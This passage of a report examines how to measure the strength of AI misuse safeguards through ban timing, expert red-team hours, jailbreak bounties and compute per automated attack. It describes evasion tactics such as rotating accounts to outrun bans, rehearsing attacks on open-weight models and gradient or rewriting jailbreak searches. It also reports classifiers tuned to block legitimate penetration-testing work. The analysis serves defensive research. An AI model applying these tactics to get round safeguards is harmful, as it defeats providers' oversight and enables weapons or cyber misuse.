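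That calculation covers only one route, and the intruder will look for the route with the lowest probability of interruption. Guards who arrive in time may still lose, so the IAEA multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that they then defeat the intruder.

### Bans and patches as the response

For a hosted AI model, detection means a classifier flags a jailbreak attempt and a person or another program confirms it is abuse. The response is a ban, which stops one account, or a patch, which stops one technique for everyone. The delay is the time the attacker still needs after the first flag to get a usable result. A classifier that also blocks the prompt is both a barrier and a sensor, like a door with an alarm.

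Suppose an attacker needs ten days of probing. At the start of each day there is a 20% chance of an alarm that staff will confirm, and the provider bans the account two days after the alarm. Alarms on the first eight days come early enough to stop the attack, so the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%. If the ban takes seven days, only alarms on the first three days come early enough, and the probability falls to 49%. Without monitoring, the probability is zero and the attacker succeeds after ten days.

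An attacker can defeat this protection by opening new accounts. If the same attacker opens five accounts and uses each for two days, every ban comes after they have stopped using the account. The probability of interruption then falls from 83% to zero, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong to one person. A banned user also keeps their notes on which prompts nearly worked, so the attack can continue after a ban, whereas a burglary ends when guards catch the burglar. Blaze points out that a burglar can similarly manipulate a safe's combination lock over several interrupted sessions.

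An attacker can also do much of the work where the provider cannot see it, by practising on an open-weight model. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that some attacks carry over from one model to another. This practice still takes time and computing power, but the provider has no chance to detect it and respond. A safeguard that takes forty hours to break therefore protects a model better if the attacker has to spend those hours on the provider's own monitored system.

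*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might combine these measures. The developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user and bans the account if they continue. Identity checks make it harder for the user to open another account, and staff report the worst cases to the authorities. The developer also updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours using newly found jailbreaks. These updates work even against someone with a hundred accounts, but only once the developer has learned of the jailbreak.

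Clymer and colleagues suggest testing bans separately from the other safeguards, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In their main test, testers keep their accounts, but they learn when they would have been banned and take a time penalty. A second red team tries to get round the identity checks, and its results determine the length of that penalty. Testing bans this way would show whether a ban delays an attacker by ten minutes or a month, which can't be learned from counting banned accounts.

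### What companies have disclosed

In November 2025, Anthropic described in unusual detail how it had responded after detecting a group using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. The attackers broke into a small number of their targets. A response that takes days can cut short a long campaign, but it comes too late for organisations that the attackers can break into within hours.

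In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a banned user who relied on their own ID would have to wait up to that long to verify another organisation. A criminal with a supply of other people's IDs would lose only the price of the next one.

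In a 2026 post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which examines conversations afterwards. Until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors", the company expects to block high-risk work such as penetration testing, even though security professionals do it every day. The post also proposes a severity scale for jailbreaks, on which Anthropic could raise a jailbreak's rating if it would take a long time to patch. The post gives no detection rate, number of bans or typical patch time, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate a probability of interruption.

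A count of bans would be hard to interpret, because a low count could mean that few people tried or that the monitoring missed those who did. The IAEA similarly warns that the absence of attacks on a guarded site does not prove that the protection has deterred anyone.

### False alarms, privacy and single sessions

Serious misuse is rare, so most alarms are likely to be false. Suppose users hold ten million conversations a day, ten of them are serious attempts at misuse, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most ten true ones. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 800 hours, or a day's work for about a hundred people. Automatic bans would avoid this work, but if a single flag triggered a ban, an innocent user with 1,000 conversations a year would have a 63% chance of losing the account within the year.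 Waiting for several flags protects that user but also lets an attacker make a few attempts without being banned.

A related choice is how wide to make the classifiers' "safety margin". Anthropic says it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company accepts that this blocks more legitimate work in exchange for greater confidence that the classifiers catch harmful requests.

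Offline monitoring also means keeping conversations and letting staff or programs read them. A provider needs some record of all ten days to recognise an attack spread over ten days. Deleting conversations sooner protects people who have discussed their health or their employer's secrets, but makes slow attacks harder to detect. Identity checks attach names to those records and shut out people who lack the right documents.

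Some attacks finish before any response could begin. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum may have the answer within a minute. Only a filter that blocks the answer can help then, because a ban can stop only later requests. Guards have more time against a thief, who still has to get away. In another part of the Sandia exercise, a thief who has taken fuel rods from a reactor site needs a further 140 seconds to leave. If the answer is only one step in a project that takes months, such as making a weapon, the police may still have time to act, but only if the company notices the conversation and reports it.

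The drug-storage rule requires light safes to be bolted down so that a thief can't carry one away and open it at leisure. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also attack its safeguards at leisure, so those safeguards need to resist attack for as long as a cipher does, without relying on anyone to detect and stop the attacker.

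## Hours of expert testing before a safeguard breaks

UL rates a safe by timing engineers as they attack it. Companies also hire people to attack their computer systems, which the security industry calls penetration testing, but the time limit in these tests is mostly there to control the cost. The client and the testers agree in advance which machines the testers may attack, which methods they may use, how much they will know at the start, and how long they have, often a week or two. Some testers start with little more than the company's name, while others have the full source code and a working account. Their report lists each weakness they found, how serious it is, the evidence for it and how to repair it.

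A security test report rarely gives the hours spent finding each weakness, because the client wants to fix the system rather than rate its security. A client who learns that ten days of testing found three serious flaws still doesn't know whether the first took an hour or a week to find.

### Effort in place of time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted to measure the effort that such a report leaves out. They borrowed from reliability theory, which describes a component by how long it runs before it fails. Running time is a poor measure of security because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. An attacker may also spend weeks practising on a different machine, or take a moment to offer an employee a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size. So they replaced time with effort, by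 which they meant a combination of money, hours and the attacker's experience and ability.

If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e, so it equals 1 − F(e), where F is the effort-success curve. The hazard rate is the chance of a breach per extra unit of effort, given that none has happened yet. In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant λ and R(e) = exp(−λe).

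Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 0.05 per hour, so a breach takes 20 hours of effort on average. The system has a 37% chance of withstanding 20 hours of attack. A tester who has already failed for 20 hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started. Only the total hours matter, so 100 people who spend an hour each are as likely to break in as one person who spends 100 hours.

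Littlewood and colleagues gave reasons to doubt this. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard rate should fall as they run out of good ones. But attackers also learn from their failures, which should raise it. The two effects might cancel out, and the researchers thought that experiments would be needed to find out. The researchers also questioned whether R(e) has to approach zero, since some systems might withstand any amount of effort.

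The same number of testing hours may be less likely to break a safeguard when split among many people. If nobody can break a system without first spending ten hours learning how it works, 100 people with an hour each will all fail, while one person with 100 hours may well succeed.

The group proposed having "tame" attackers try to breach a designated system that records what they do, and interviewing them about it. They advised starting with systems of modest security, because researchers would see too few breaches of strong ones to learn anything.

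### Students as attackers

Some of the same researchers then ran two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995, *Towards operational measures of computer security*). At Chalmers University in Sweden, undergraduates attacked a network of computers while the experimenters continuously recorded the students' actions. Based on this and similar experiments, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) divides an attack into three phases.

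In the learning phase, attackers are still getting to know the system and seldom succeed. A breach at this stage is mostly luck, according to the companion article *Security intrusion process* (1997). In the standard phase, they use methods that others have published, and breaches come much faster. When those methods run out, attackers enter the innovative phase, where they have to invent new ones and breaches become rare again.

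During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard rate predicts. So the simple formula worked for students using known methods on a network with many known holes. That evidence doesn't cover the innovative phase, where attackers of a well-defended system will spend most of their time.

### Anthropic's classifiers

AI companies now run experiments of this kind with hundreds of recruited attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an input classifier and an output classifier that guarded Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. From 800 applicants they invited 405, including professors, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. They counted 183 as active, meaning that the person sent at least 15 queries and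 had at least three blocked by the classifiers.

The participants received ten forbidden questions, a description of the system's design and the promise of a bounty. An answer counted as a success if an automatic grader found that it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Over two months they submitted 113 reports, and none contained a jailbreak that defeated the classifiers on all ten questions. One report seemed to, but the team traced that success to a fault in how it had deployed the classifiers and did not count it, although a real attacker could have exploited the same fault.

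To estimate the effort, the team divided the usage logs into short periods and counted those in which each person was active. They calibrated the totals against the hours participants reported in a survey. The result was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. The team warned that self-reports may have made the figure too high.

This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. No company could sell a product that refused so many requests, so the 4,720 hours are weak evidence of how long a classifier that a company would deploy could withstand attack.

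In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. The company judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

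The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. A grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to make a weapon could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

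Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report four later campaigns, each against a different design. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against a design like the original, with separate input and output classifiers. Four of them produced answers to all eight questions and had taken an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own account. The next design used a single classifier that judges each answer together with the question. Testers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the only one that produced answers to all eight questions took 100 hours. Another version uses less compute by having a small classifier pass suspicious exchanges to a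 larger one. Testers found five vulnerabilities in it in 569,000 queries, after an average of 33 hours each, and none produced answers to all eight questions. The newest design guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours of work, testers found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours and did not produce answers to all eight questions.

The first two figures (27 and 100 hours) are for attacks that answered every question and the last two (33 and 30 hours) are for attacks that did not, so the hours alone do not show that the second design was by far the strongest. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to compare vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because the designs received different amounts of testing. That rate fell from 0.019 for the oldest design to 0.009 for the next two and 0.005 for the newest.

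These rates are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the newest design were only as strong as the second, there would be about a 50% chance of testers finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The improvement for ordinary users since the prototype is much clearer. The newest design flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic, compared with the prototype's 44%. The second and third designs refused slightly fewer, just under 0.04%.

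### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models from many companies by attacking them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another model released six months later. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

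In ten minutes, the testers found and applied an attack that was already public, whereas they spent the seven hours developing a new one. In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, the first test ended in the standard phase and the second in the innovative phase. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore arises because the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. Defenders still benefit if attackers can no longer rely on copying.

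The gain applies only to some models and some requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others took about five hours. The institute's attacks on an open-weight model were about as fast as those on poorly defended hosted models.

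Davies attributes the improvement more to companies' investment in defences than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Companies have concentrated their investment on defences against biological weapons requests, so the time needed to find a biological jailbreak is a very poor predictor of how well the same model resists a request for malware. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

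In April 2026 OpenAI reported a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse in the model's system card, the document that describes its safety tests. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards before launch, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier version. The institute couldn't check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI sent back had a configuration error. Other outside testers helped confirm that later versions resisted earlier jailbreaks better, but OpenAI gives no hours for those tests.

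The institute tested GPT-5.6 before its July release and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours, according to a summary by the security company Penligent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes a large automated search for jailbreaks, which the company measured in computing time instead of expert hours.

| Model | Domain | Testers | Access | Hours to a universal jailbreak |
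|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prototype classifiers | CBRN weapons | 183 bounty participants | Design described, feedback on a first submission | None in about 4,720 group hours |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public challenge | Chemical weapons | 339 members of the public | Instant grading | One in about 3,700 group hours |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, separate classifiers | CBRN weapons | Bounty participants | Query credits | 27 (average of four) |
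| Claude Opus 4, single classifier | CBRN weapons | Bounty participants | Query credits | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4, two-stage classifier | CBRN weapons | Bounty participants | Free queries, sample questions with grading criteria | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, newest classifiers | CBRN weapons | Bounty participants | Free queries, sample questions with grading criteria | None in about 1,736 group hours |
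| Unnamed model | Biological misuse | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | About 0.2, with a public attack |
| Unnamed model, six months later | Biological misuse | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | More than 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | UK AI Security Institute | Version supplied before launch | 6 |

### Why the hours are hard to compare

The hours in the table can't be used to rank safeguards, so they don't show that Claude Opus 4's are more than ten times as strong as GPT-5.5's. The most obvious reason is that some rows give one person's hours and others a whole group's. Finding the single high-risk vulnerability in Claude Sonnet 4.5's safeguards took 30 hours if we count only the finder's time and 1,736 if we count everyone's.

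Counting only the hours of testers who break a safeguard makes it look weaker than it is, because this leaves out everyone who worked as long and found nothing. If one tester succeeds after 20 hours and nine others give up after 40 hours each, the average discovery time is 20 hours, but the group worked 380 hours to find one break.

The group's total can be wrong in the other direction. Treating 183 people with 26 hours each as equal to one person with 4,720 hours assumes the constant hazard rate that Littlewood and colleagues doubted. If the best attack on the prototype would take one expert three months to develop, few people in that group, if any, worked long enough to find it.

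The result can depend heavily on the attackers' skill and tools. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions against the two-stage design. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The table's "None" for that design therefore applies only to the bounty participants. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than the seven hours its expert took to develop a similar attack.

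Testers also start with different amounts of knowledge. The institute's team has attacked leading models for two years and applies what it has learned to each new one, but its hours are counted from zero every time. Anthropic's participants received a description of the safeguards or examples of how the grader worked, which an outsider would have to work out. Usage logs don't record the time testers spend thinking or practising on another company's model, though Littlewood and colleagues would have counted it as effort.

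Testers also don't have to worry about being banned. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of theirs refused, to exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 9,900 of the 198,000 queries in the newest campaign, which produced one high-risk vulnerability. A provider that watches for repeated flags would have closed many ordinary accounts long before that. Clymer and colleagues propose adding a time penalty for each ban, which would include some of the effort of replacing accounts in the hours.

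The definition of a break matters just as much. In the test of the prototype, nine reports answered at least seven of the ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. If seven answers had been enough, the test would have recorded nine breaks in 4,720 hours instead of none. If Sharma and colleagues had required the same detail as an unguarded model, the best report would have answered only five questions. They also found that many high-scoring answers were long or only loosely related to the forbidden question, and were probably much less useful than their scores suggested.

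Even a successful jailbreak may make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two working attacks. The model normally answered 74% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. Two jailbreaks that each took 30 hours could therefore differ a great deal in how much they would help someone planning a weapon.

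Most of these problems shrink when the same team attacks two models with the same questions and the same standard for success. The institute's 40-fold increase, or its contrast between five hours and ten minutes on a single model, is therefore more informative than any absolute number in the table. Even so, Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the testers have improved, a model that takes them seven hours today is harder to break than one that took them seven hours a year ago.

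## Bug bounties and the market price of a break

A company can also measure attacker effort by offering a reward for a break and seeing whether anyone claims it. Software companies call this a bug bounty. The result is in dollars and reflects the hours, tools and skill required, because anyone considering the offer has to judge whether the work would cost more than the reward. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rating products this way, by their cost to break: "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability".

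### What a reward says about cost

When someone claims a reward, the amount paid is an upper bound on the cost of breaking the system. If a tester sells a working attack for $10,000, Schechter argues, a criminal could have bought it from the same person for the same price. To find a lower bound, the company offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. The unclaimed reward is then a lower bound on the cost of finding another, because anyone who could have found one for less would have profited by reporting it.

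A lower bound on the cost of a break can be correct and still far too low. Schechter's example is the prize of up to $200,000 that the company RSA offered for breaking its keys. Breaking RSA-2048 would take a trillion GPU-years and cost tens of billions of times the prize.

If the reward is too high, the company overpays for every bug. Schechter therefore suggests starting low and raising the reward over time. The tester with the lowest costs can't wait for a bigger reward, because the tester with the next-lowest costs would claim it first.

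The lower bound is valid only if enough skilled people know about the offer, trust the company to pay, and can't get more from another buyer. Doubts about payment lower the bound. Suppose testers think a successful break has only a 50% chance of being paid, because someone else may have reported the flaw first or the company may reject the report. A $25,000 reward is then worth $12,500 to them, and nobody who expects to spend $15,000 will try. If nobody claims the reward, the company learns only that the cost to break exceeds $12,500.

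### What exploit brokers pay

The rival buyers are exploit brokers, who buy working attacks on phones and software and resell them to clients without telling the manufacturer. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* lists the prices that the broker Crowdfense and others advertised as of early 2026. TrendAI itself runs a bounty programme and the Pwn2Own hacking contests. In the table below, a full chain is a set of flaws that together get an attacker through every layer of a product's protection.

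| Target | Defenders pay | Crowdfense offers |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain that needs no action by the user | Up to $2 million (Apple) | $5–7 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | Up to $250,000 (Google) | $1.5 million |
| Home router | $3,000–25,000 (Pwn2Own) | $50,000 |

TrendAI reports a gap of 20 to 40 times for phones, but it compares the broker's prices with contest prizes. The broker's prices are about three times the maximum award that Apple introduced in November 2025, and bonuses can raise that award above $5 million.

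Brokers pay more than defenders because their clients want to use the attack, which stays useful only while the manufacturer doesn't know about it. Defenders buy the flaw to fix it. Researchers accept less from them partly because they get public credit and an assurance about how the buyer will use their work. Some researchers will sell to whoever pays most, but others would refuse to sell to a criminal at any price, so a criminal may have to pay more than Schechter assumed. If nobody claimed Google's $250,000 bounty for a while, that would be weak evidence that a Chrome break costs more than that to produce, since its finder could have asked a broker for $1.5 million.

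Advertised prices are also only a rough guide to what brokers pay. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that Crowdfense's top offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024. Before that rise, according to SecurityWeek, the head of its competitor Operation Zero said Crowdfense was probably paying more than its outdated public list showed. Prices depend on demand as well as difficulty. TrendAI considers $100,000 for an attack on a company firewall surprisingly cheap, because spies have used single attacks of this kind on hundreds of victims.

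### Returns over time

A bounty programme may receive fewer reports as it ages even though the product still has plenty of flaws. In a 2017 study of programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne, Thomas Maillart and colleagues found that the chance of finding another bug in the same product fell too fast for higher rewards to make up for it, so researchers had good reason to move to new programmes with easier bugs. When reports stop, the cost to break may have risen above the reward, or the best researchers may have gone elsewhere. Fixing reported bugs may not raise the cost much. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate over long periods.

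Some of Apple's rewards were still unclaimed in late 2025 because no researcher had shown a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, which protects Macs from malicious software, or broad unauthorised access to iCloud accounts. Apple responded by offering $100,000 for the Gatekeeper bypass and $1 million for the iCloud access, much like the rising reward that Schechter proposed. The company has paid more than 800 researchers over $35 million since 2020, so skilled researchers presumably know of the offers and expect to be paid.

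AI has since made some breaks much cheaper. In August 2026, a researcher at the security firm XBOW used AI agents to build a full Chrome exploit chain in six days. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026), the AI charges were about $40,000 and Google paid its top reward of $250,000. The researcher estimated that the same job used to take a four-person team six to nine months. At an assumed $15,000 per person per month, that would cost $360,000 to $540,000, more than the reward. The six days exclude months of preparation, including an earlier chain that took two months.

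Brokers' clients may also lose the secrecy they pay for. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that an attack on heavily studied software now stays useful for less time, because someone else's AI may soon find the same flaw. d'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between too many such attacks and too few.

AI-written reports take little effort to produce, and they have made bounties harder to run. The platform Bugcrowd saw submissions more than quadruple in three weeks of March 2026, and most were false alarms or low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In October Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

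The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had closed their bounty in February for the same reason. But by April the reports were mostly very good, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on the blog of curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg. They arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all showed signs of AI help, and 15 or 16% described real vulnerabilities.

A bounty is evidence only about the period when it was open and the tools people had then. People couldn't pay to use XBOW's agents in 2024, so a reward that went unclaimed that year doesn't show how hard the break would be with them.

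### Rewards for jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks, mainly those that would help with biological weapons. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its prototype classifiers, but nobody found one. It then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question took an average of 27 hours to find, so the full reward would come to more than $900 an hour. That is far more than the finder's time would normally cost, though other participants also spent unpaid hours searching.

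Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the current programme, which pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Accepted participants can attack a free copy of the company's latest model and classifiers at any time.

In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. When OpenAI repeated the offer for GPT-5 that autumn, the prompts also had to avoid triggering moderation. If nobody won, the reason could therefore be that moderation caught the jailbreaks, even if the model failed to refuse them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* reduced the number of questions to five in April 2026. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. It didn't say whether anyone had claimed the earlier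 $25,000 reward.

Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme in 2026 for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for them, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The programme can bring in useful reports, but without a reward, a lack of reports would not set a lower bound on the cost to break.

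In October 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, launched a contest with the largest recent prize fund, $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) explains in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that contestants hide instructions in material such as web pages, hoping to hijack an AI agent that reads them. Because the attacker is an outsider and the victim is the agent's user, the results will provide little evidence about safeguards against malicious users.

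| Target | Bar | Top prize | Entrants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype classifiers, 2024 | All ten CBRN questions | $15,000 | 405 invited, 183 active | No valid universal jailbreak |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Universal CBRN jailbreak | $25,000 | Number not stated | Four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
| Anthropic's latest model, ongoing | Universal biological jailbreak | $35,000 | Vetted, number not stated | Not stated |
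| GPT-5, 2025 | One prompt, ten questions, no moderation triggered | $25,000 | Vetted, number not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April–July 2026 | One prompt, five questions, no moderation triggered | $25,000, later $50,000 | Vetted, number not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | Universal biological jailbreak | $50,000 | Vetted, number not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Cyber jailbreak, no threshold stated | None | Open to anyone | Not stated |
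| Gray Swan contest, 2026 | Hijacking an AI agent | $300,000 in total | Open, from a community of about 15,000 | Not stated |

### Why an unclaimed jailbreak bounty is weak evidence

Outsiders often can't tell whether anyone has claimed a reward unless the company announces it. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's program need the company's permission to disclose jailbreaks, even ones it has already fixed.

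Vetting and NDAs also reduce the number of people who could claim a reward, since someone with a working jailbreak can't collect unless they are accepted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty but thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that the pool of capable and willing testers was already shrinking because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne, and a company that selects testers by affiliation and experience might well have rejected such a person.

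Those who do qualify may doubt that they will be paid. Anthropic grades submissions by an internal rubric at its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer has an incentive to understate a jailbreak's severity, since a serious one is embarrassing to admit. People who search for jailbreaks outside a bounty programme also take a legal risk, because they are breaking the provider's usage policies and the usual promises not to take legal action against security researchers may not cover them.

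Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers publish their findings on X instead of accepting an NDA. Someone who prefers public credit to $25,000 can leave the bounty unclaimed even if the jailbreak took only an afternoon.

It is also hard to check whether another buyer would pay more. The broker price lists that TrendAI collected cover phones, browsers, firewalls and business software, but not jailbreaks. Few people may be willing to pay for jailbreaks, or they may be traded in secret. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate channel might sell on a black market. Some attackers would never sell a jailbreak because they want to use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

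Nobody is known to have claimed the $50,000 reward, which suggests that few of the accepted participants had a jailbreak they were willing to submit on OpenAI's terms. It doesn't establish that a jailbreak costs $50,000.

### Bounties as continuous testing

A bounty can still be useful as a continuous test, whereas paid testers who leave after two weeks can't test the next version. Schechter wanted companies to keep measuring the cost to break until they retired a product, and AI providers have more reason than most to do so because they change models and filters so often. Anthropic lists continuous assessment among its programme's aims, along with checking whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

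Researchers outside these programmes have fewer ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The pair say that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report such jailbreaks to developers, but Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* provides a form for universal biological ones.

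Barton-Cooper and Gleave want paid programmes that run all year and cover both biological and cyber misuse. Researchers would sign NDAs that keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let them describe their work in general terms after a fix. Later, an independent clearing house would grade reports about every company's models by one published standard and pay rewards from a shared fund. It would also publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends the center reports about AI systems.

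A clearing house could also try Schechter's rising reward on several models at once. Suppose it offered $10,000 for a jailbreak of each model, raised the reward by $10,000 every month, and reset it after each fix. If people kept claiming the reward for one model at $20,000 while the reward for another climbed to $100,000, buyers and governments could compare the two fairly, because the rules and the pool of attackers would be the same for both. The clearing house could publish those prices without revealing any prompts.

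## Money and computing power per automated break

A program that searches for jailbreaks can record everything it runs, so researchers can calculate the cost of an automated break without asking anyone how many hours they worked. Most tests with such programs still report only the attack success rate after a fixed number of queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues objected that this rate is the same for a model that complies at once and one that complies only on the last try.

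Counting queries would not be enough either, because some attacks need far more computing per query than others. The team compared three kinds. A template attack puts the request into a ready-made framing and needs one answer from the model per try. A rewriting attack also runs a second language model, which rephrases the prompt after each refusal. A gradient attack uses the model's parameters to calculate which changes to the prompt would make the model more likely to comply, and tests 128 of them at every step. All three attacks broke a model with no safety training every time, but the gradient attack used 6.4 times as much computing as the template attack to reach a 50% success rate on it.

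### The risk-compute curve

Running a text of L tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations. For each step of an attack, Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations used by the target model, the rewriting model if there is one, and a judge (another model that decides whether the answer is harmful). They then plot the success rate, which they call risk, against the average total per request. They call this version of the effort-success curve the risk-compute curve.

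Suppose a team attacks 100 requests, each try uses 10 units of computing power, and the attack on a request stops once it succeeds. If 30 requests succeed on the first try, the risk is 30% at an average of 10 units per request. The other 70 get a second try, which raises the average to 17 units. If 20 of those succeed, the risk is 50%, so the compute to 50% risk is 17 units.

That figure is infinite for any attack that never reaches 50%, even if it comes close. The team therefore also calculates average efficiency, the risk an attacker gains per unit of computing over the whole curve. On one model, neither the rewriting attack nor the gradient attack reached 50%, but the rewriting attack was seven times as efficient. The published formula gives the curve's average height, which has no units, but the results are in risk per trillion operations. The figures are therefore more reliable for comparing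 attacks than as absolute values.

### Ten small models

The ten models in the study had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The team attacked them with 200 harmful requests from one public test set and 100 from another, and repeated every run ten times. The models ranked almost identically on the two sets, though the sets share some requests.

Four of the ten were versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, from successive stages of its training. Each cell below gives the trillions of operations needed to reach 50% risk, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

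| Latest training stage | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 9 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 59 (100%) |
| Imitating example answers | 52 (50%) | Not reached (42%) | Not reached (31%) |
| Learning which answers people prefer | 41 (67%) | 80 (75%) | 521 (52%) |
| Solving tasks with checkable answers | 26 (90%) | 72 (79%) | 504 (54%) |

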